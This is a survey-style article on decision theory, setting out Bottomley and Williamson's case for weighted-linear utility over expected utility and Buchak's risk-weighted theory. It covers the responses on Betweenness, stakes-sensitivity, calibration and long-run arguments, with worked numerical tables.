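# Responses to Bottomley and Williamson's defence of rational risk aversion

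## What Bottomley and Williamson defend

Decision theory studies how a rational person chooses when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard doctrine since the 1940s has been expected utility theory (EU). Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and a gamble is any option with several possible outcomes, each with a probability. According to EU, a gamble is worth the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. Two gambles with the same average are therefore equally good, even if one has a nearly certain outcome and the other could end in ruin.

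Most people do care about that difference, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether they are making a mistake. In *Rational risk‐aversion: Good Things Come to Those Who Weight*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) argue that EU is too strict about risk and that the best-known philosophical alternative is also wrong. Christopher Bottomley is at Princeton University. Timothy Luke Williamson is now an assistant professor of philosophy at Columbia and was formerly a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The article appeared online in 2023 and in print in May 2024, in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (volume 108, number 3, pages 697–725).

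1. EU rules out some preferences about risk that a reasonable person can have.
2. Risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to make room for such preferences, violates Betweenness. This is the principle that someone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent to a random choice between them, and Bottomley and Williamson hold that rational people obey it.
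3. Neither EU nor REU allows stakes-sensitivity, which means having a different attitude to risk when the amounts at stake are larger.
4. Weighted-linear utility theory (WLU) permits the preferences that EU rules out, satisfies Betweenness and allows stakes-sensitivity.

Bottomley and Williamson conclude that we should adopt WLU. Buchak agrees with them that EU is too strict, but disagrees about Betweenness and the stakes. A defender of EU can accept Betweenness, since EU also satisfies it, but will deny that the preferences EU forbids are reasonable.

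### The preferences that expected utility theory rules out

Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities of a gamble's outcomes, and u₁, u₂ and so on for their utilities. Then

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

This formula allows for one kind of caution about money. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. She prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, which EU explains by the second $50 adding less utility than the first. Bob makes the same choice for a different reason. He values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. EU can represent his choice only by assigning less utility to his second $50, as it does for Alice.

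For a single choice, that may do no harm. The trouble shows up across pairs of choices, and the classic pair comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. People choose between

- $1 million for certain, and
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing;

and then between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

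Most people take the certain million, and then take the 10% chance of $5 million. They can reason that a certain million is a lot to put at risk, but that someone who will probably leave with nothing anyway may as well give up one percentage point of probability for a much larger prize. Yet no utilities fit both choices. The 10% chance of $5 million has the higher expected utility only if 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1m), and the certain million has the higher expected utility only if that sum is less than 0.11u($1m).

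The two choices also break Independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which one a person prefers. Both of Allais's choices can be built from a simpler one, between a certain $1 million and a gamble with 10 chances in 11 of $5 million and 1 chance in 11 of nothing. If a person has an 11% chance of getting the option they pick and an 89% chance of getting $1 million instead, the choice is between the certain million and the 89/10/1 gamble. If the 89% chance is of nothing, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. By Independence, anyone who prefers the certain million in the simpler choice must play safe in both of Allais's choices.

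EU can be defended here in two ways, both of which Buchak mentions and rejects. One is to describe the outcomes more finely. Perhaps getting nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing, in which case the inconsistency disappears. The other is to say that most people are irrational in these cases. Unless both replies fail, Bottomley and Williamson's first premise gives no reason to abandon EU.

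### Buchak's alternative and the trouble with Betweenness

Buchak's theory starts from a different way of writing the same average. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best. The person is sure of getting at least u₁, and has some probability of moving up to u₂ or better, a smaller probability of moving up to u₃ or better, and so on. EU multiplies each step up by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak multiplies it by a function r of that probability:

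REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is just EU. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the minimum counts for less, so a coin flip for $0 or $100 is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100, or $25, to someone who values money linearly. Buchak holds that r measures how a person goes about realizing their aims, by securing a decent minimum or by keeping a high maximum open, and that it represents neither a belief nor a desire. She thinks rational people can differ in this. Easwaran (2026) extends the theory in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

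Buchak's coin flip also shows how REU conflicts with Betweenness. A person with r(p) = p² is indifferent between the flip and $25 in cash. Suppose another coin decides which of the two they get. They then have a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100. The REU of this gamble is (0.75)² × 25 + (0.25)² × 75 = $18.75, so they would pay up to $6.25 to avoid a random choice between two things they regard as equally good.

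Bottomley and Williamson consider this a serious defect that philosophers have overlooked. Whether it is irrational to pay to avoid the coin is a separate question, and much of their case against Buchak depends on the answer.

### Weights that depend on how good an outcome is

WLU also gives bad outcomes extra weight, but it gets there by another route. Each outcome has a weight w(u) that depends on its utility, and for a cautious person w falls as utility rises. The value of a gamble is

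WLU = [p₁w(u₁)u₁ + … + pₙw(uₙ)uₙ] / [p₁w(u₁) + … + pₙw(uₙ)]

Dividing by the total weight makes the result a proper average, so 100 for certain is always worth 100. If w is constant, it cancels out, leaving EU. An outcome gets extra weight because of how bad it is, not because it ranks below the others, as Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* explains in applying WLU to charitable spending.

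The mathematics is much older than the article. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) traces it to work by Chew and MacCrimmon in 1979, which Chew, Fishburn and others refined over the next few years. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) report in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that Bottomley and Williamson use w($x) = 1/(1 + ⁴√x) as their working example of a weight function. This gives a weight of 1 to winning nothing, 1/2 to winning $1 and 1/11 to winning $10,000.

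A similar function is easier to work with by hand. Let w(u) = 1/(1 + √u), and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 100 and 150. These numbers are illustrative, and Bottomley and Williamson do not use them. The weights are then 1 for $0, about 0.091 for $1 million and about 0.075 for $5 million. The table gives the value of each Allais option, and of the smaller gamble, under all three theories.

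| Option, in utilities | EU | REU, r(p) = p² | WLU, w(u) = 1/(1 + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 89% chance of 100, 10% of 150, 1% of 0 | 104 | 98.5 | 93.7 |
| 11% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 11 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 10% chance of 150, otherwise 0 | 15 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10-in-11 chance of 150, otherwise 0 | 136.4 | 124.0 | 64.5 |

On these utilities, EU ranks the riskier option higher both times, while REU and WLU both yield the popular pattern. WLU does so because the effect of an extra one-point chance of getting nothing depends on how likely that result already is. In the 89/10/1 gamble, the 1% chance of getting nothing contributes 0.01 to a total weight of about 0.098. It therefore has about a tenth of the weight in the average, which is enough to bring the gamble's value below 100. When getting nothing is by far the most likely result, it already has about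 99% of the weight in either option. Raising its probability from 89% to 90% makes hardly any difference, so WLU ranks the option with the larger prize higher.

WLU also satisfies Betweenness, because mixing two gambles mixes the numerators and denominators of their fractions in the same proportion, so the value of the mixture is always an average of the two original values. If both gambles are worth 25, every random choice between them is worth 25. Lin (2026) proves in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that every preference of this weighted kind satisfies Betweenness.

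WLU also violates part of Independence. In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Davis and Wildeford (2023) point out that Independence splits into two principles: Betweenness, which REU violates, and homotheticity, which WLU violates. Homotheticity requires that mixing two options with the worst possible outcome, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. The last row of the table shows both violations. Someone who follows WLU prefers the certain 100 to the smaller gamble (64.5), but prefers the gamble once both are mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Someone who follows REU with r(p) = p² prefers the smaller gamble (124) to the certain 100, but prefers the certain 100 once the gamble is mixed with an 89% chance of 100. They value that mixture at 98.5, less than either of the options mixed, which violates Betweenness. Bottomley and Williamson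 therefore cannot object to Buchak's theory merely because it drops part of Independence, and their case depends on Betweenness being the part worth keeping.

### Loose change and large sums

The same weight function is stakes-sensitive, making a person mildly cautious about small gambles and very cautious about large ones. In a coin flip for a utility of 0 or 1, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the flip is worth 0.25/0.75, or a third of a unit. This is two thirds of its expected utility of a half. In a flip for 0 or 100, the weight of the better outcome falls to 1/11, and the flip is worth about 8.3, a sixth of its expected utility of 50. REU with r(p) = p² gives 0.25 and 25, half the expected utility in both cases, and EU gives the full expected utility in both.

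Bottomley and Williamson, quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, describe the attitude they have in mind as very responsive to bad outcomes but "almost risk-neutral" about safe gambles. Something like this attitude appeared in an experiment that Binswanger published in 1980, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite. Farmers in India chose among lotteries with real payoffs, some larger than a month's income. Nearly all were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the sums grew.

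This evidence concerns money, though, and defenders of EU can reply that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A person can then be nearly neutral about a bet for pocket money and very cautious about a bet for their house. Buchak cites a result of Matthew Rabin's against explanations of this sort. Under EU, someone who refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they are, must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. But Rabin's result is a problem for EU only when people are already cautious about small bets. It does not apply to a person who is close to neutral about small sums and cautious about millions, which is the contrast Bottomley and Williamson use to introduce the problem. Their third premise is safer as a claim about utility itself, namely that even after allowing for what each outcome is worth to someone,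 that person may reasonably be more cautious when more is at stake.

Bottomley and Williamson also need the stakes premise because betweenness and the Allais choices do not single out WLU. Lin discusses another theory that handles both, Gul's 1991 disappointment aversion model, in which outcomes better than the gamble's overall value count for less. In that model a coin flip between 0 and x is worth x/(2 + β), where β measures the aversion to disappointment. This is the same fraction of x however large x is, so Gul's model, like REU, fails to be stakes-sensitive. Someone who is not persuaded by the stakes premise could therefore accept everything else Bottomley and Williamson say about EU and REU and still adopt Gul's model.

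Bottomley and Williamson call their contribution a "novel normative interpretation" of WLU. The normative question was not new, since Fishburn was already asking in 1988 what was wrong with EU as an account of rational preference. An interpretation is still needed, because a person's choices do not settle what the weights are. Lin notes that one can always rescale utilities and weights together so that the best and worst prizes both have a weight of exactly 1, with every preference unchanged. In the Allais example, the utilities 0, 100 and 150 become roughly 0, 10.9 and 11.3, and the weights become 1, 0.83 and 1, so weight no longer falls steadily as outcomes improve. The claim that it does fall assumes that 0, 100 and 150 were the right utilities to begin with, and that there is a fact about how good the outcomes are for the person beyond what the person would choose. Buchak calls this the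 realistic picture of utility, and observes that the opposing view, on which utility is constructed from preferences, seems to be more popular among contemporary philosophers.

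## Must a rational person be indifferent to randomizing?

Bottomley and Williamson call Betweenness a "compelling normative constraint", and the simplest argument for it uses the example already described. A person with r(p) = p² who is indifferent between a certain 25 and a coin flip for 0 or 100 would pay up to 6.25 to stop a second coin from choosing between them. Someone who follows WLU would pay nothing, because a random choice between two equally valued gambles has the same value as either one.

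### Whether the coin adds anything

A defender of Buchak can reply that the second coin matters because it creates a new gamble. Compared with the certain 25, the gamble lowers the chance of getting at least 25 from 1 to 0.75, which is a loss of 10.94 for this person. It also adds a 0.25 chance of 75 more, which is worth only 4.69 to them. The difference is the 6.25 they would pay.

Buchak designed REU to allow this kind of reasoning. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she argues that people may care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum, maximum and spread. On her account, risk-averse people value extra probability of an outcome more the more likely that outcome already is, so they like to "get to certainty". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak compares the risk function to a view about fair shares among one's possible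 future selves. The original flip gives 100 to half of those selves. The second coin reduces that share to a quarter and leaves another quarter with nothing.

Buchak wrote all this before Bottomley and Williamson's article came out, and she appears not to have replied to it. Her replies to other critics are even earlier. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she answers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who defend EU. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she deals with the Allais preferences and with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

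Easwaran's January 2026 generalization of REU does not cite Bottomley and Williamson either. Easwaran lets the risk function take values in an infinite range, so that the worst or the best outcome can take priority over all the others. The resulting rule still respects stochastic dominance, so it ranks one gamble above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. One can work on that problem without taking a side on Betweenness, so the missing citation is not evidence that Easwaran rejects their argument. But his account of Buchak's motivation helps her defender. He says she holds that means-ends reasoning requires every possible improvement to count for something, though it need not count in proportion to its probability. Someone who takes a certain 19 over the coin meets that requirement, since the coin could leave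 them with nothing.

The harder cases for Buchak come from Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, who reaches much the same objection without citing Bottomley and Williamson or using the word "Betweenness". Doody compares a bet that pays 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 2 with a bet that pays 3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 1. With r(p) = p², both bets are worth 2.125, but a coin toss between them is worth 2.031. Yet the toss has the same average (2.5) and variance (0.75) as each bet. It is also not a mean-preserving spread of either bet. A mean-preserving spread of a bet has the same average but pushes the outcomes further apart, and Buchak defines general risk aversion as disliking such spreads. The toss has a wider range than either bet, but Doody points out that a wide range does not by itself make a gamble riskier.

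Buchak's defender can correctly reply that the toss has a lower minimum than the first bet and a smaller chance of yielding at least 3 than the second. REU also does not require preferences to follow variance. But the defender still has no standard measure of risk, independent of r, on which the toss is riskier than both bets.

Doody then replaces the coin with the person's own indecision. One door leads to a choice among the two bets and $2.125 in cash, and another leads to $2.0625. Someone who follows REU and values money linearly is indifferent among the three prizes behind the first door and prefers each of them to the $2.0625. They may reasonably think themselves equally likely to pick any of the three. If they do, opening the first door is worth only $2 to them, so they should open the second.

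They could try to choose by considering the prizes one at a time, either keeping a prize or rejecting it and choosing between the other two. But rejecting any prize leaves a toss-up worth less than $2.125, so they keep whichever prize they consider first. They could instead decide on a plan in advance and stick to it, but Doody, following Johanna Thoma, answers that a follower of REU who does this will end up choosing approximately as EU recommends. This puzzle does not arise for someone who follows WLU, because for them a toss-up among equally good prizes is as good as any one of the prizes.

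### Why stop at Betweenness?

A defender of EU can accept all of this and ask why Bottomley and Williamson do not go further. Independence is just Betweenness plus homotheticity, the condition on mixing with the worst outcome, which WLU drops. Burghart, Epper and Fehr prove this in *The Two Faces of Independence* (2014), given a few standard assumptions about preference. Their proof can be read geometrically, by plotting all the gambles over three fixed prizes as points in a triangle and joining the points between which a person is indifferent. Betweenness makes these lines straight. Homotheticity gives them the same slope as one moves toward or away from the corner for the worst prize. Together they make the lines straight and parallel, as they are in EU.

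WLU keeps the lines straight and lets the slopes vary. REU with r(p) = p² does the reverse, which shows up in the same coin flip for 0 or 100:

| Option | EU | REU, r(p) = p² | WLU, w(u) = 1/(1 + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain amount worth as much as the flip | 50 | 25 | 8.33 |
| Coin toss between that amount and the flip | 50 | 18.75 | 8.33 |
| Coin toss between that amount and 0 | 25 | 6.25 | 1.71 |
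| Coin toss between the flip and 0 | 25 | 6.25 | 2.94 |

The last two rows are awkward for WLU. If the coin lands one way, the person gets 0 whatever they chose. If it lands the other way, they get one of two things they regard as equally good, so it is unclear why they should prefer the flip. This challenge is much older than Bottomley and Williamson's article. Burghart and colleagues trace it to Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson, who defended Independence in the early 1950s by arguing that only one of a gamble's outcomes will happen. If their argument shows that a coin toss between equally good things adds nothing, it seems to show the same about a coin toss with 0.

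The problem also has a version that unfolds over time. Suppose the coin is tossed first and the person chooses only if it does not land on 0. Before the toss, someone who follows WLU prefers planning to take the flip, at 2.94 against 1.71. If they then get to choose, they will abandon that plan for a certain 8.34. Doody cites an argument of this general kind that Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1988. It targets every theory that drops Independence, so it applies to WLU as well as REU.

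The best answer available to Bottomley and Williamson draws on their premise about stakes. Drazen Prelec observes that Betweenness is equivalent to a particular diagnosis of why people violate Independence, namely that their risk aversion depends systematically on how good the gamble is. A coin toss between two options worth 8.33 is itself worth 8.33, so it gives the person no reason to change their attitude to risk. Mixing both options with 0 makes the prospect much worse, and someone with little to lose may reasonably be bolder. Betweenness leaves room for that because, as Payró (2025) notes, it does not constrain choices involving more than two objects. A preference between two gambles can therefore reverse when a person mixes both with a third that is better or worse than either.

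They can add that some familiar preferences conflict with homotheticity alone. Burghart and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair comes from mixing each option in the first with a 75% chance of nothing. Allais's original choices don't settle which half of Independence to give up, but anyone who finds Kahneman and Tversky's pattern reasonable must give up homotheticity, whatever they think of Betweenness. REU with r(p) = p² cannot produce this pattern for any utilities, so Buchak would need a risk function of a different shape.

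Neither rival has to accept this. A defender of EU can say that both patterns are mistakes, however common, and that the utilities already account for what a person stands to lose. A defender of Buchak can ask why a person's attitude to risk may depend on how good a gamble is overall, but not on how its outcomes are spread. Bottomley and Williamson need a reason for allowing only the first, and they can't get one just from the thought that randomizing adds nothing.

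### What people do when offered mixtures

Many people do not obey Betweenness. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles, some of which were mixtures of others. They found widespread violations and ruled out cyclic preferences as the explanation. They also fitted three theories, each with one more parameter than EU, to data from nine studies, and all three fitted much better than EU. One of them, Gul's disappointment aversion theory, satisfies Betweenness, so a good part of EU's poor fit must be due to something other than violations of Betweenness.

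Burghart and colleagues ran a later experiment in Zurich in 2013, which Burghart (2020) reports. Participants repeatedly chose one of nine gambles over the same three prizes, either 40, 20 and 0 Swiss francs or 60, 40 and 20. The nine gambles lay along a straight line in the triangle, and the experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice. They analysed 110 people whose choices passed basic tests of consistency, and counted someone as satisfying an axiom if their choices fitted it better than those of 95% of simulated random choosers.

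By this standard 37 people satisfied Independence. Either 74 or 76 satisfied homotheticity (the working paper gives both figures), so 37 or 39 people satisfied homotheticity but not Independence, and they must have violated Betweenness. The experiment does not show whether the remaining third satisfied Betweenness, so the total who did is between 37 and 73 of the 110.

These results give Buchak less support than they seem to. Someone with r(p) = p² dislikes mixtures, so they would choose a gamble at one end of the line, much as a follower of EU does, and would pass the test for Independence. The test mainly detects violations by people who choose from the middle, which suggests they like mixtures. REU can represent such people, but only with a risk function that makes them risk-seeking in Buchak's sense.

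The fact that many people violate Betweenness does not show that a rational person may do so, since people also make mistakes. But Bottomley and Williamson cannot entirely dismiss how common these violations are. If the popularity of Allais's choices is any evidence that they are reasonable, the popularity of violating Betweenness is also some evidence that violating it is reasonable. A more informative test is whether people still violate Betweenness when they can see that a gamble is a coin toss between two others. Camerer and Ho found that violations were less systematic when they presented mixtures in this two-stage form, which is some support for Betweenness as a norm that people respect once they notice it applies.

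Camerer and Ho's explanation is that people do not treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. A follower of REU could do the same by valuing each stage separately, which would make the coin toss between a certain 25 and the flip worth 25. But a single ticket for the same prizes at the same overall odds would still be worth 18.75, so the value would depend on the number of stages.

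## Objections to weighting outcomes by how good they are

Someone who follows WLU gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so the value they place on a gamble depends heavily on where zero falls on the utility scale. With w(u) = 1/(1 + √u), a coin flip for 0 or 100 is worth about 8.3. If there is already a utility of 10,000 that the flip can't affect, the outcomes become 10,000 and 10,100, their weights are nearly equal, and the flip adds about 49.9, close to its expected 50. Even a background of 100 raises its value to 42.1. Against any fixed background, the flip is worth 50 under EU and 25 under REU with r(p) = p².

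This problem came up when Laura Duffy applied the theory in Rethink Priorities' report on risk aversion and charitable spending. She notes some debate about whether WLU has to take background utility into account. She sets the background at zero, so that only the difference a donation makes counts, because she thinks nobody can currently estimate the utility of the whole world. A reader commented online that Duffy had already estimated baseline utilities to apply REU and could reuse them. The reader added that if the background is a problem for WLU, it is also a problem for REU.

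A fixed background doesn't change how much a gamble adds under REU, but an uncertain one can. If a separate coin sets the background at 0 or 10,000, a coin flip for 0 or 100 adds 37.5 under REU instead of 25. Applying REU therefore requires knowing how the background might vary, and applying WLU also requires knowing how good it is in absolute terms.

Bottomley and Williamson could look for weights that stop a fixed background level of utility from affecting how gambles compare. Only exponential weights, w(u) = e^(−cu), do this, because adding a constant to every utility then multiplies every weight by the same factor. But these weights fall so fast that improving a prize can make a gamble worse. With c = 0.01, a coin flip for 0 or 100 units of utility adds 26.9 to any fixed background, while a flip for 0 or 1,000 adds less than 0.05.

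Counting only differences, as Duffy does, has its own problem. Suppose a coin flip will set the world's utility at 0 or 100. One donation adds 10 either way. Another adds 110, but only if the world would have been at 0. Judged by the difference it makes, the second donation is a coin flip between 0 and 110, which is worth 8.8 with the square-root weights, so the first is better. Yet the first donation leaves the world at 10 or 110, while the second leaves it at 110 or 100. Anyone who cares about the world should prefer the second. REU leads to the same mistake if the first donation adds 40 and the second adds 140.

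Counting everything also has the awkward result that events in remote parts of space and time can affect which action is best, even though nobody can change those events. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point this out about "timid" theories, which allow someone to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. They aren't criticising Bottomley and Williamson, and WLU with the square-root weights isn't timid, since a large enough prize always makes up for a small added risk. But it still makes remote events relevant to which action is best.

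The best reply is probably to apply WLU to a person's own good, so that the background is the rest of that person's life. It is less strange that someone whose life is going well should be bolder. But the 100 at stake is measured in utility, so it already reflects how much the prize matters to a person who has plenty. On this reading, a person's caution depends on how large the stakes are compared with what they have, so the same 100 can call for great caution or almost none.

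### What preferences reveal about the weights

If a person's preferences among gambles are all there is to go on, EU leaves two things about utility open, the zero and the unit, much as with temperature. Fishburn proves this, and also states a uniqueness result for a wider family of theories that includes WLU. Applied to two outcomes with utilities a and b, it says that preferences fix the quantity w(a)w(b)(a − b), up to a positive multiple. It follows that one can make the replacements

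u′ = (αu + β)/(γu + δ) and w′ = w(γu + δ)

without changing any preference, provided that γu + δ is positive for every outcome and αδ is greater than βγ. Setting γ to 0 gives the freedom that EU allows. Lin's rescaling of the Allais example uses the extra freedom, which is large. One can also keep the utilities of $0 and $5 million at 0 and 150 and give $1 million any utility in between. Each row of this table produces exactly the same choices.

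| Utilities of $0, $1 million, $5 million | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 100, 150 | 1, 0.091, 0.075 |
| 0, 75, 150 | 1, 0.061, 0.038 |
| 0, 140, 150 | 1, 0.455, 0.528 |

Even someone who follows expected utility theory can look cautious under this kind of redescription. If their utilities are 0, 50 and 100 with equal weights, then utilities of 0, 33.3 and 100 with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 fit their choices equally well. So we can't infer an attitude to risk from the weights unless something else settles the utilities.

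REU does better here. Buchak explains that each part of her theory corresponds to a recognizable feature of preference. The utilities reflect which trade-offs between outcomes a person treats as equal, within gambles that rank events in the same order. The risk function reflects how much compensation the person wants elsewhere in a gamble for a change in its best event.

Bottomley and Williamson's best reply is to measure utility without using gambles. Fishburn describes the traditional method of asking for the amount x such that a person prefers $100 to x exactly as strongly as they prefer x to nothing. If the answer is $40, then $40 has half the utility of $100, taking nothing as zero. Once the utilities are known, choices among gambles determine the weights, up to a common factor. In moral cases there may be a more direct method. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*,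 assumes that curing one more person of blindness is equally valuable however many others have been cured. Someone who thinks that strength of preference means nothing apart from choices under risk will reject the first method, and perhaps the second.

A formula such as 1/(1 + √u) gives different results depending on the unit in which u is measured. If the unit is made a hundred times larger, a coin flip for 0 or 100 becomes a coin flip for 0 or 1. The formula values the flip at 8.3 old units before the change, but at a third of a new unit, or 33.3 old units, after it. Anyone who uses the formula has to justify a particular unit or change the formula along with the unit.

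Fishburn also raises an objection to the axioms behind weighted utility. He describes a person who is indifferent within each of these pairs:

- $0 for certain, and a coin flip between winning $2,000 and losing $1,000;
- a 50% chance of winning $2,000, otherwise nothing, and an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000;
- a 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing, and a 70% chance of losing $1,000 with a 30% chance of winning $2,000.

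He thinks this does not seem unreasonable, but no utilities and weights fit all three indifferences. Given the first two, WLU requires the 70% in the third to be 80%. The person need not violate Betweenness, which only requires that indifference lines be straight and not cross inside the triangle of gambles over these three prizes. WLU also requires all the lines to meet at one point outside the triangle, unless they are parallel as in EU. One can therefore accept all of Bottomley and Williamson's arguments for Betweenness and still want a more flexible theory. They could answer that few people have such precise indifferences, and that moving from 70% to 80% is a small change to accept for a simple rule.

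### Small bets and large ones

Rabin's argument against EU, which economists call a calibration argument, derives extreme caution about large bets from modest caution about small ones. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth in some range. Under EU, the $100 they might lose must matter more than the $110 they might gain. If an extra dollar never matters more than the one before, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every additional $210 of wealth. A range of $20,000 contains 95 such steps, after which an extra dollar has less than one eight-thousandth of its original value. Hardly any prize can then make up for a moderate loss. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, calculate that this person must also refuse a flip between losing $3,450 and gaining $10 million.

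Safra and Segal extend Rabin's argument to many rivals of EU, including Chew's weighted utility, the mathematics that Bottomley and Williamson use. In 2009 they showed that much weaker conditions are enough for theories that satisfy Betweenness. A follower of WLU prefers a gamble to a certain utility s exactly when the average of w(u)(u − s) over the gamble's outcomes is positive. A follower of EU with w(u)(u − s) as their utility function would make the same choice. Rabin's argument therefore applies to this function, provided the person's caution at other levels of wealth carries over to it. The conditions in Safra and Segal's theorems are there to guarantee this.

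As with EU, though, the result does not apply to people who are almost neutral about small bets, and these are the people Bottomley and Williamson have in mind. For example, suppose someone with $300,000 values money linearly, applies the square-root weights to total wealth and measures utility in dollars. They will accept the flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, as they would with any wealth above about $1,070. They would want a possible gain of about $150,000 to risk $100,000 on a flip, and neither attitude is absurd.

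WLU is harder to reconcile with a well-off person who refuses the small bet. Stefánsson (2018) argues that such caution can be rational. He considers a person who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, perhaps because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please. He says an influential argument that this is irrational depends on an assumption that believers in rational risk aversion should doubt.

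REU allows for such a person without leading to absurd caution. If r(p) = p² and utility is linear, the person accepts a coin flip when the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, whether the loss is $100 or $100,000. Safra and Segal make the same point about rank-dependent theories with linear utility, which include REU. They also give a version of Gul's disappointment theory that satisfies Betweenness and requires the gain to be twice the loss at any scale. They add that a calibration argument against such theories has to be a separate one, which starts from people refusing small bets while already exposed to other risks.

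Bottomley and Williamson can keep their claim about stakes despite the calibration results, but they can't also present WLU as a solution to Rabin's problem. The results assume that people care about final wealth, so Bottomley and Williamson could avoid them altogether by applying the weights to gains and losses instead of total wealth. But that would bring back the difficulties with counting only differences.

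### Accuracy and redescription

Pettigrew's (2015) *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* defends EU against its rivals in general, with Buchak's theory as the main target. One of its arguments treats the value someone gives an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Buchak illustrates this with a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each paying 100 or nothing, and the option of a certain 50. A follower of EU values each bet at 50, and a follower of REU with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for EU and 6,250 for REU, so the EU estimates are more accurate either way. A follower of WLU with the square-root weights values each bet at 8.3, for a still larger total error of about 8,472.

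Buchak has two answers. One is that a cautious person cares more about errors when the true value is low. The other is that the value of an option measures how well it serves a person's aims and was never meant as an estimate. In this example, the follower of REU sensibly takes the certain 50.

Bottomley and Williamson can give either answer, and the first works better for them. The WLU value of a gamble is the number that minimizes the expected squared error when each squared error is multiplied by the weight of the true outcome. In Buchak's example, the weighted squared errors add up to about 833 for WLU and 2,727 for EU, however the coin lands. Buchak concedes that REU has to give up the idea of accurate estimation, unless accuracy depends on where an outcome ranks within its gamble. Under WLU, accuracy depends only on how good the outcome is, not on its rank. A defender of EU can still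 object that the same error makes an estimate no less accurate when the true outcome is bad than when it is good.

Pettigrew also argues that EU can accommodate all the preferences REU allows, by treating "100 as a result of this gamble" as a separate outcome with its own utility. Buchak replies with a gamble whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pettigrew's method produces new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their probability-weighted average equals the gamble's REU of 4.14, but they rank the best outcome lowest. Subtracting 3 from each original utility changes no preferences, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the best outcome now ranks above the worst. Buchak concludes that the new numbers mix up how good an outcome is with the person's attitude to risk.

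WLU can be redescribed in a similar way, with the same defect. For the flip for 0 or 100, the new utilities are 0 and 16.7. Adding 100 to the original utilities while keeping the weights the same changes the new utilities to 183.3 for the worse outcome and 33.3 for the better one. But Bottomley and Williamson are in a weak position to object to this, because preferences alone do not separate utility from attitude to risk under WLU either.

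### The long run

Another argument for EU is that caution makes little difference over a lifetime. Johanna Thoma directed it at REU, and Wilkinson generalizes it before arguing that it fails. He compares a donation that cures one person of blindness with one that has a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. In a single choice, someone with r(p) = p² strongly prefers the certain cure, which has an REU of 1, compared with 0.0101 for the risky donation. But if they face the choice often enough, always choosing the risky donation has the higher REU, because totals far below the average become less likely. If they adopt the best plan and stick to it, they will then choose as a risk-neutral person would. Wilkinson says this switch happens at 11 choices, but an approximate calculation with the REU formula gives about 320,000, far more than a donor is likely to face.

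Wilkinson does not discuss WLU, but the argument also applies to the square-root weights. Over a long series, the long shots are worth about 50 cures less under WLU than their expected total, and each choice of a long shot adds an expected 0.01 of a cure over the safe option. By a similar approximation, the switch therefore comes much sooner, at about 5,000 choices. With exponential weights the switch would never come, but better prizes would count against a gamble once the range of possible totals grew wide.

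Wilkinson finds several exceptions to the long-run argument. People can go on choosing cautiously if they are extremely averse to risk, if the options have equal expected value, or if a few decisions have very high stakes. The last exception helps Bottomley and Williamson, since they most want to allow for caution when stakes are high. Even at high stakes, though, a person's other decisions matter. Wilkinson points out that with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value has at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. Any plausible theory, including WLU, then favours that option.

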